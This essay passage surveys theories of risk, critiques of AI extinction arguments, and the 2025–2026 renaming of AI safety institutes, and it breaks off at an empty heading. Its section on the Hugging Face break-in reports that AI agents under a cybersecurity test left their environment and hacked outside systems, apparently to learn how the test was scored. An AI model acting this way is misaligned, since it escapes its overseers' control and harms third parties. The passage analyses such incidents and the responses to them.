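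In his handbook chapter, also called *Risk and Culture* (2016), John Adams goes further and rejects the usual contrast between real and perceived risks, because risk concerns the future, which exists only in people's imagination. Adams is right that people make every estimate of risk, but some estimates are better than others. An insurer that badly underestimates the number of house fires will go bankrupt, however well the estimate suits its culture.

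### Foucault and Ewald: risk as a way of governing

In his 1978 lectures on the history of government at the Collège de France, Michel Foucault compared how European authorities had dealt with different diseases. They fought plague by dividing up a town and telling people when they could leave their houses. In the eighteenth century, they fought smallpox by counting deaths by age and place, comparing the chances of dying with and without inoculation, and trying to bring the worst rates closer to the average. This let them govern by managing a population's statistics, with less need to give each person an order.

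His former assistant François Ewald applied this idea to insurance. In his essay "Insurance and Risk" (1991), he wrote that "nothing is a risk in itself". A falling roof tile is a danger, and it becomes a risk when someone counts such accidents across a population and puts a price on them. Ewald's main historical case was a French law of 1898 that worked much like the later American compensation laws. Judges no longer had to decide whose carelessness had injured a worker, because the law treated accidents as a regular and predictable cost of industry. The insurance paid for the worker's lost earnings, though it could not undo the injury.

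Insurance works best when losses are mostly independent, so that one house fire doesn't cause many others. Losses from AI may not be independent, because thousands of firms build on the same few models and a single fault could affect all of them at once. Extinction can't be insured against at all, since nobody would be left to pay or collect, so by Ewald's definition it is a danger that can't be turned into an insurable risk. Governments now discuss it in the vocabulary of risk management anyway.

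The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows risk used as a way of governing. The European Commission usually presents the law as four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment | A ban |
| High risk | Software that screens job applicants | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
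| Limited risk | A customer service chatbot | A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties |

The EU AI Act defines risk much as engineers do, but officials do not calculate it for each product. Instead, legislators sorted most systems by use. Hiring software is on the high-risk list whether or not a particular program is biased, because a mistake could deprive someone of a livelihood. Sorting by use avoids the problem of missing statistics, but it also means the tiers reflect political decisions about which uses matter. Ewald's remark that nothing is a risk in itself applies well to these tiers.

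Once the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect, a developer of hiring software will have to look for hazards and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases it will also check its own compliance. Beck would probably have asked why the seller of the software, rather than the job applicants, decides how much risk is acceptable.

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and presumes that one carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Regulators can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, which is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, so the law uses something they can count as a stand-in. The stand-in is crude, because a newer model may be more capable than an older one that took more computing to train.

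The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. An agent that gets out of its developers' test environment might therefore fall outside the law.

### Critics of extinction talk

Several scholars have used such ideas to criticise how people discuss existential risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied how academic papers make an AI catastrophe seem plausible. They searched two indexes of academic literature in September 2024, found 188 separate items, and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with AI and existential risk. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

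Calculations were very common in these papers. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Several cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make their authors seem able to calculate the future. They also think that a claim to reduce a catastrophe's probability by some percentage pressures politicians to act on it.

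A follow-up to that survey supports them, because an estimate that changes by decades with the wording of the question is a poor basis for precise policy. In 2023 the same researchers questioned a larger group, and the date for human-level AI moved to 2047. A differently worded question, about when machines could do every human occupation, produced a date of 2116.

Bareis and colleagues are less convincing about political influence. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in 2023, and that a group worried about extinction helped draft California's SB 1047. But the governor vetoed that bill, and most of the AI Act's high-risk list concerns matters such as jobs, schools and policing. They also write that the investor Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central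 to American policy, but he has publicly dismissed the danger. These examples show that politicians have heard the argument about extinction, but not that it has displaced other concerns.

Bareis and colleagues also complain that almost none of the papers considered the chips, electricity or money that an uncontrollable AI would need. This criticism is fair to the 81 papers but less fair to the field, which does much of its work outside academic journals, as they partly acknowledge when they describe the limits of their search. A month before they ran it, for example, the research organisation Epoch AI published a long report on whether shortages of power, chips or data would slow AI training before 2030. Their search also turned up some eccentric work, including a proposal to build humanoid robots as humanity's heirs.

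Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible outcomes that politicians should prioritize. Their article appeared in January 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside computer systems. A review written today would have to discuss AI acting outside its developers' control, because it has already happened, although those incidents do not show that extinction is likely.

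In *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat closely read 31 texts from the public debate about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts for AI wrote 13, people who feared catastrophe wrote 10, and the rest were by critics of both groups or gave several views. The researchers relied on Reinhart Koselleck's idea that some political concepts raise expectations beyond what experience supports, and help to bring about the future they seem to describe.

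Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that enthusiasts and catastrophists shared several assumptions. Both groups wrote about AI's effect on "humanity", which hides that some people lose more than others. Both described AI as an independent agent, which makes it harder to hold its makers responsible. And both wrote as if a single future were approaching fast and required immediate action. The researchers worry that this urgency leaves no time for democratic debate and gives power to the experts who say they understand the emergency. They add that they are not recommending inaction.

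The charge of false certainty fits some of what they have written, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that "everyone will die" if we go ahead, but not the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which only asked governments to make reducing the risk a priority. Urgent demands also don't always shorten debate. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, which would have given legislatures and the public more time.

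Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also argued that many claims about AI's progress lacked technical support, but this part of their article soon became dated. They cited studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, struggled with arithmetic and with programming problems published after its training. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cited research by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen to dispute the claim that GPT-4 had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that its successor, GPT-4.5, had passed.

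Their political argument does not depend on AI being weak, because who decides what to do about AI matters even more if systems are improving quickly. Confident forecasts also remain a problem. In early 2024 *Time* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected human-level AI in two to three years. That period is nearly over, and there is still no agreed test of whether he was right.

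In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Simeone (2022) compared the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi. Bostrom thinks the possibility of superintelligence is enough to justify preparing for it. Floridi called it "a mere logical possibility" and wanted people to deal with plausible problems. He complained that those who describe AI as the greatest threat to humanity write as if most people did not already live in misery.

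Simeone explains the difference using the environmental writer Rob Nixon's idea of "slow violence", which is harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning from buried waste, so that many people don't recognise it as violence. Bias in a search engine's suggestions works in a similar way. Bostrom, by contrast, describes a takeover that might last "an hour or two". Simeone argues that a sudden takeover attracts more attention than thousands of small injustices because it makes a better story.

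This explains well why some dangers are easier to tell stories about, but slow dangers can also be large. People could hand one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take those decisions back, which would be both slow violence and an existential catastrophe.

Simeone also noticed that Bostrom's case was less dramatic than it first appeared. In 2015 Bostrom wrote that he was not predicting a sudden explosion of machine intelligence soon. He mainly doubted that AI would have another "winter", a long collapse in funding and progress, as severe as the earlier ones. So far he has been right. Simeone wrote that "all signs" indicated the potential for superintelligence lay dormant, and described GPT-3 as not yet publicly available. ChatGPT came out the same year he wrote this. None of this affects Floridi's complaint about present suffering, which never depended on how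 fast AI would improve.

### Why an unlikely catastrophe can deserve attention

Bostrom answered people who refuse to estimate probabilities for superintelligence by writing that "refusing to offer probabilistic predictions would not make the epistemic problem go away". A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as though the probability were very low, whether or not it has stated an estimate. Knight's remark about single cases supports Bostrom. Stating an estimate at least lets other people criticise it.

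Simeone quotes another reply, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 confidently dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens. Experts who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were right.

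The argument for attention becomes suspect when it relies on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. In a 2013 article that Bareis and colleagues cite, Bostrom considered a future containing at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (1 in 100 million) would save an expected 100 million lives. By that arithmetic, almost any project is worth more than a hospital if its backers claim, without anyone ever being able to check, that it makes extinction very slightly less likely.

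Most people who worry about AI don't need this argument, because they don't think the probability is tiny. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was about 5%. If that were the probability of extinction alone, the expected death toll would be about 400 million, without counting future generations. The 5% is an opinion too, with all the faults that Bareis and colleagues describe. But it means the main disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is, and better evidence could narrow it.

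Neither a theory of why people fear something nor a history of that belief can replace evidence about whether it is dangerous. Asbestos was among the hazards in the debate that Douglas and Wildavsky joined. Even if Americans singled it out for cultural reasons, it causes cancer, and doctors established this by studying people who had worked with it.

Paying attention to an unlikely catastrophe can also take little effort. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated how quickly a fireball would lose energy, concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself, and went ahead. They could calculate this because they had a good theory of how hot gases behave. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system far more capable than today's would behave, so they still survey one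 another's opinions.

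## Policy documents: from "AI safety" to "AI security"

English speakers usually call protection from accidents "safety" and protection from enemies "security". At Los Alamos, whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a question of safety, while the physicist Klaus Fuchs breached security by passing what he learned there to the Soviet Union. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and Britain replaced it with "security". Official documents are a good source for the reasons ministers gave and the tasks they assigned, but a less good one for what the staff did each day.

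### One word or two

"Security" originally meant freedom from worry rather than protection. In *Security* (2013), the literary scholar John Hamilton traces the word to the Latin *securitas*, from *se-*, "without", and *cura*, "care" or "worry". People could be secure because they had nothing to fear or because they were careless. English writers used the second meaning for a long time. When Hecate in *Macbeth* calls security "mortals' chiefest enemy", she means that an overconfident king will stop looking out for danger. "Safe" comes from *salvus*, "unharmed", so it described a person's condition rather than a state of mind.

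German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and engineers who need the distinction add a second word or borrow the English ones. A German newspaper translating the British institute's old and new names could have printed *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* both times. The Chinese word *anquan* is just as broad. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a document with the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework". Its translators rendered *anquan* as "safety" in that title and as "security" in the committee's name, which refers to cybersecurity.

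French has separate words for safety and security, but specialists disagree about which is which. In aviation, *sécurité* is protection from accidents and *sûreté* is protection from hijackers, while the nuclear industry uses them the other way round. France's AI institute, created two weeks before Britain renamed its own, has *sécurité* in its name.

A change of wording that seems significant in English may therefore be invisible in other languages. A shared word can also hide a disagreement. A British official and a Chinese official could both sign a promise to cooperate on *anquan* while one is thinking of AI escaping human control and the other of political stability.

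### Noise and Eve

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a paper by three computer scientists at Ohio State University, explains the difference with a message Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might change a few characters by accident. Alice can guard against this with a checksum, a number she calculates from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. But a checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and calculates a new checksum to match. To catch her, Alice needs a calculation that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

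The three define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem requires something valuable, a weakness, and an adversary who wants to exploit it. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can keep its records private but be unsafe because it is biased. Work on one can also interfere with the other. For example, opening up a model so that engineers can find its faults may also reveal those faults to attackers.

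The distinction between safety and security matters because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 3 of 10,000 ordinary conversations last month, the rate will probably be similar next month. If attackers found three ways past its safeguards last month, they may have shared them with thousands of people by now, so that count is a poor predictor of next month's attacks.

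These definitions don't match government usage well. If someone downloads a model without safeguards and uses it to write scam letters, nobody has attacked the model, and it has produced what its user intended, so the case fits neither definition well. Yet the British government gives fraud as one of its main examples of an AI security risk. The Ohio State group mostly uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI from attackers, while the government mostly uses it to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. The group also puts both bias and loss of control under safety, but when Britain renamed its institute, it excluded bias and kept loss of control.

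### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The official names changed in this order:

| Date | Summit or institution | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | AI Safety Summit |
| November 2023 | British and American institutes | AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | AI Action Summit |
| February 2025 | British institute | AI Security Institute |
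| June 2025 | American institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | Network of institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | AI Impact Summit |
| October 2026 | American institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, so it treats both attacks and accidents as matters of safety. It also mentions bias and privacy.

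At Seoul six months later, governments used "safe" alongside "innovative" and "inclusive" in their declaration and agreed to link their institutes in a network. Sixteen companies promised to choose and publish the thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable.

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

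Australia still used the word "safety" when it announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped the name. The Australian institute's general manager also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force, so an institute with "safety" in its name can have military ties.

### Britain's institute under two names

Peter Kyle announced the British name change three days after the Paris summit closed. The UK government press release justified the new name as reflecting the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". A written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, went further, describing these risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In his letter to the committee chair, Kyle added that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation.

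He also told Axios that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". Fortune (2025) described "a very similar note" in his remarks and the American ones. The timing makes it plausible that Britain wanted to please Washington, but this evidence is circumstantial, and nothing in the official papers confirms it.

The claim about what the institute had always focused on doesn't match its published remit. In 2023 the government wanted it to "explore all the risks", beginning with social harms, as eWeek pointed out when the name changed. The institute had also listed biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" because it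 moved attention from bias and transparency to crime and national security (UKTN, 2025).

Kyle also had the institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. He told it to test models from any country, writing that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." But the statement to Parliament also praised American companies for taking security seriously and called on "the democratic world" to keep its lead in AI. China, which signed a declaration about safety in 2023, would have found it harder to sign a statement like this.

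Much stayed the same after the institute was renamed. Its first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each, covered oversight and control of highly capable systems as well as misuse, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute still writes on its website that governments should make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its researchers also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject that extends well beyond crime and national security.

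Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was therefore roughly right about loss of control, which the Ohio State group would call a safety problem, but misleading about bias, at least as a stated aim. It is harder to establish how much work on bias the institute lost, because a remit lists subjects and not hours of work. That would require comparing staff lists and test plans from before and after February 2025.

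In July 2026 the government moved the institute from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October ministers promised it another £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used both words for the same worry, connecting the money to growing concern about "AI safety" after "security incidents" during testing.

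Then "safety" came back. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wanted agreement on four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
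- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Scientists at the institute were evidently still working on what they called safety, despite its name. But none of the four principles mentions bias or discrimination. The government had started using the word "safety" again without returning to those subjects, which it had dropped earlier, so the institute's name was a poor guide to how the government treated them.

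### Washington's new names

The American institute changed its name on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reason was that national security had long served as a "guise" for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. But in the next sentence he described national security as the renamed institute's purpose, writing that the center would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

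According to Investing News Network, the old institute was supposed to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models, assess risks and publish safety benchmarks. The new center kept the testing of dangerous capabilities and voluntary agreements with developers, but its standards would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical misuse. Its new duties were to search foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control) and to guard against what the administration considered excessive regulation by foreign governments.

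The phrase "from safety to security" describes the British change better than the American one. The new words in the American name were "standards" and "innovation", and security appeared in the list of tasks.

The second American change went further. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The stated reason was that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order also tells agencies not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old term where they can avoid it. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.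 For now, the new term therefore covers software as ordinary as a spam filter.

Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person. American officials who want to warn about such a machine now have to use another word or explain each time that they don't mean systems such as spam filters. Trump ordered officials to propose a new legal definition, which could restore some of the distinction.

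Anyone studying the word's history will have trouble too. *Super intelligence* (2017) is a web page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center. The page is dated 2 June 2017 but was edited on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order. A historian who searched government websites by date would conclude that American officials were writing about super intelligence in 2017. Counts like Brigitte Nerlich's would need archived copies of the pages.

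Trump and the heads or senior executives of several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the signatories. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to commission independent outside assessments, and to set up board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The areas they named were cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems.

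The Accord is voluntary, though the White House calls it "morally binding". It keeps the safety researchers' term "alignment" and places it alongside dangers that a defence ministry might list. Its other declared purpose is to preserve America's technological advantage, and Amodei told the meeting that "we can win safely".

TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend what the government should do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Putting an intelligence chief in charge is better evidence of a turn towards security than any of the names.

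### Whether this is securitisation

Political scientists have a theory about what happens when leaders call something a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and called the process securitisation. It has three steps:

1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life.
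2. The speaker argues that ordinary politics can't deal with the threat and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
3. The audience, perhaps a parliament or the public, accepts the argument.

If the audience refuses, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The American response to the attacks of September 2001 went through all three steps, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, in under seven weeks. A threat described this way may still be real. Buzan and his colleagues were interested in what the speaker gains by calling it a security threat, and they generally preferred to leave issues to ordinary politics, where people have time to argue.

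Kyle's announcement fits the first step fairly well, since he promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The second step is missing, because he offered a research team, some partnerships and more testing, none of which needed emergency powers. According to the press release, the institute will also raise public confidence and so get more people to use AI, whereas a minister who wanted emergency powers would have more reason to alarm the public. Raising confidence is closer to the old Latin meaning of security, freedom from worry.

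In the American case, the threat is that China will win the AI race. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has made winning the race a top priority for national and economic security, and his government has used that priority to justify fewer rules for companies. A president can revoke his predecessor's orders and a secretary can rename an office within normal politics, although one could call the looser rules an exceptional measure because they exempt a powerful industry from the kind of oversight that other industries accept. Trump came nearest to exceptional measures when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which puts one man's judgement in place of rules, but he wrote this to dismiss the danger, not to declare an emergency.

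Burnham sounded most like the speaker in the theory. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point", called for nations to act urgently and insisted that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". But he was talking about safety, and he proposed a cabinet committee, a bill that has to pass through Parliament and an international agreement a year away. He also told MPs that the institute was "highly uncertain" about its own conclusion, which a speaker trying to end debate would be unlikely to volunteer.

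The documents therefore contain a lot of security language and new roles for the intelligence agencies, but few exceptional measures. They also suggest that whether a speaker says "safety" or "security" is a bad test for securitisation, because either vocabulary can present a threat to survival. Secrecy would be a better sign. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American center has stopped publishing its research, which resembles secrecy, but it doesn't establish why. The center has also lost staff and has no permanent director, so it may lack the people to publish.

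### Whether security talk lowers the bar

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that appeals to national security make AI systems less safe and ultimately make the country less secure. During the Cold War, they write, governments and engineers set limits on how much risk a nuclear or defence system could carry, and later systems had to stay within them. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Companies, and some organisations concerned with AI safety, argue that America is in an arms race and must move quickly. Officials who believe this will accept weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than they would for a radar or a missile. An enemy could then exploit the model's faults, for instance by planting false material in its training data.

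Suppose a military system is allowed to fail in at most 1 of 10,000 uses, but a general in a hurry accepts an AI model that fails in 1 of 100. The model may make the army faster, but over 1,000 uses the expected number of failures rises from at most 0.1 to 10.

Defenders of the institutes can reply that testing continued under the new names, as it did in Britain. The British institute recently compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. The open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither the companies nor a growth-minded government had much reason to welcome this finding about danger.

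The reply is weaker for the United States. The center gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center may well still be testing AI systems, but it no longer publishes its reports on how safely they perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Some people fear that politicians will soften the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and attention.

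Even a complete record of tests would answer only part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, because tests measure a model's behaviour but don't set the threshold for how much bad behaviour is too much. The institutes could not block a release under their old names, and the announcements of the new ones give no figure for acceptable risk, so nobody can use these documents to show that governments lowered a threshold. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is a better example of a limit abandoned under competition. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is persuasive as a warning about buying AI for the military, but the renaming of two institutes gives it little support and doesn't count against it.

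### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are hard to classify as either safety or security problems. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, which it was putting through a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they had mostly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

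To Hugging Face this was an attack, because the intruders looked for weaknesses and used them as a human burglar would, but to OpenAI it was an accident, because nobody there had wanted the agents to leave the test. The event went from one category to the other in four days, although nothing at Hugging Face changed in that time. The Ohio State definitions distinguish attacks from accidents by intention, but it isn't clear whose intention should count. The break-in was a security failure if the agents' goal of learning about the scoring is enough to make them adversaries, but a safety failure if only people can have the relevant kind of intention.

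American agencies have since added a third category, the "SI control incident". In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that get round the limits their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the action was instructed, so that would be an ordinary attack.

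National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, so Hugging Face could correctly report a cybersecurity incident and OpenAI a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident.

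However, the word "uninstructed", like "misalignment", can draw attention away from the people who approved the test. OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face, and agents learn to care about scores because their developers reward them for scoring well. The agencies partly guard against this by advising companies to assess the risks before starting a training run or a test, and to go ahead only when their leaders are satisfied. But the company still decides what risk is acceptable, an arrangement Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

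Most of the practical advice comes from the security tradition. Companies should give agents as little access as possible, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect them to "frequently locate and exploit" any weakness. These precautions are designed for an adversary. Unlike noise on a telephone line, a capable agent under test may search for a gap in its confinement, even though nobody sent it to attack anyone. Engineers therefore need security methods to prevent what is, by its cause, a safety failure.

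NIST had begun to work on this before the break-in. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The agency may divide its revised guidance in two, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would deal with cybersecurity incidents, and Part B with misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam letters would then fall under Part B, whereas the British government treats such criminals as a security risk.

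People who respond to an incident often have to act before they know how to classify it. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified them. Staff had to shut the intruder out and restore the services before anyone knew who, if anyone, had sent it.

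## Trust, transparency and privacy: what the public is asked to accept and what it is shown

Under Andy Burnham's principles for AI safety, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. A government could build this confidence by making AI systems better, or by persuading people that the systems are better than they are. Philosophers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, the qualities in a person, firm or system that warrant that attitude. Companies and governments often present transparency as the link between the two, because people who see how a system works can find it sound and so trust it. But seeing how a system works doesn't always tell people whether to trust it, and watching for misuse can invade their privacy.

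### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). In one of her examples, Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. For Baier, trusting someone means leaving something you care about in their power and counting on their goodwill, as parents do when they leave a child with a babysitter.

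Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, used her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures to question the constant calls for institutions to restore public trust. More trust is not always better. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff should have trusted him less. O'Neill thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. To do that, they need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the specific task they are trusted with, since a good primary school teacher may be a bad bus driver.

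Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, connect safety with technical standards and trust with relationships. They observe that talking to a chatbot resembles talking to a person more than using any earlier technology did, and suggest that this is partly why users accept its answers. They want policymakers to build trust as well as safety, since safety alone won't justify using AI in many parts of society. But a chatbot's prose is just as fluent when its answer is wrong, so trust based on its human-like manner can't help users tell a good system from a bad one.

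In another of their examples, which is more useful, diners trust a restaurant to prepare food properly and trust it less if they get food poisoning. A diner usually finds out about bad food within days, whereas a woman rejected by a biased hiring model may never find out about the bias. Experience corrects her misplaced trust much more slowly, so she depends more on somebody inspecting the model.

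### "Trust and safety" and "trustworthy AI"

The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online shopping. Buyers on auction sites had to pay strangers before seeing the goods, and people who feared being cheated would stop buying. By the early 2000s eBay had a trust and safety team to deal with fraud. Social media companies later gave the same name to the staff who remove harassment, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. These staff have had a professional association since 2020. AI companies now use the name for teams that enforce their rules on users, usually separate from the researchers who work on alignment. As the name suggests, companies hope to gain trust from the safety these teams provide.

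In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, and in April 2019 they published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines list seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Safety is therefore only one part of trustworthiness. When John Tasioulas later complained that "safety" was being used to cover many different values, European officials already had a broader word for them.

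One of the 52 experts, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the term "trustworthy AI" as soon as the guidelines appeared. He wrote that only human beings can be trustworthy, so the term is conceptual nonsense, and he called it a marketing story that industry had invented. He had also worked on a list of "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, and he complained that the final text turned them into "critical concerns".

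Mark Ryan made the philosophical objection more carefully in "In AI We Trust" (2020), which examines three accounts of trust. In the first, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do what you expect. The second adds that they act partly out of goodwill towards you, and the third adds that you can hold them responsible if they let you down. AI systems can satisfy only the first account, which Ryan regards as describing reliance rather than trust. He also thinks the word "trust" can shift responsibility away from people. An employer who says "we trusted the software" makes it sound as if the hiring model, not the employer, let the rejected women down.

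The expert group had a partial answer. It acknowledged that people don't usually speak of trusting machines, and wrote that trust should extend to the people and processes behind a system. The requirements also led to a checklist for developers, which the group published in 2020, and the EU AI Act later turned several of the requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems. Inspectors can test compliance with these duties, such as whether a hiring program keeps logs, without deciding whether software is capable of goodwill. The Act also bans social scoring, one of the uses that had worried Metzinger, but it doesn't apply to military systems.

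This answer works for the law but not for advertising. A company that meets the legal requirements for logging and oversight may call its product "trustworthy", and customers may then trust it in areas that nobody has tested.

### Seeing without knowing

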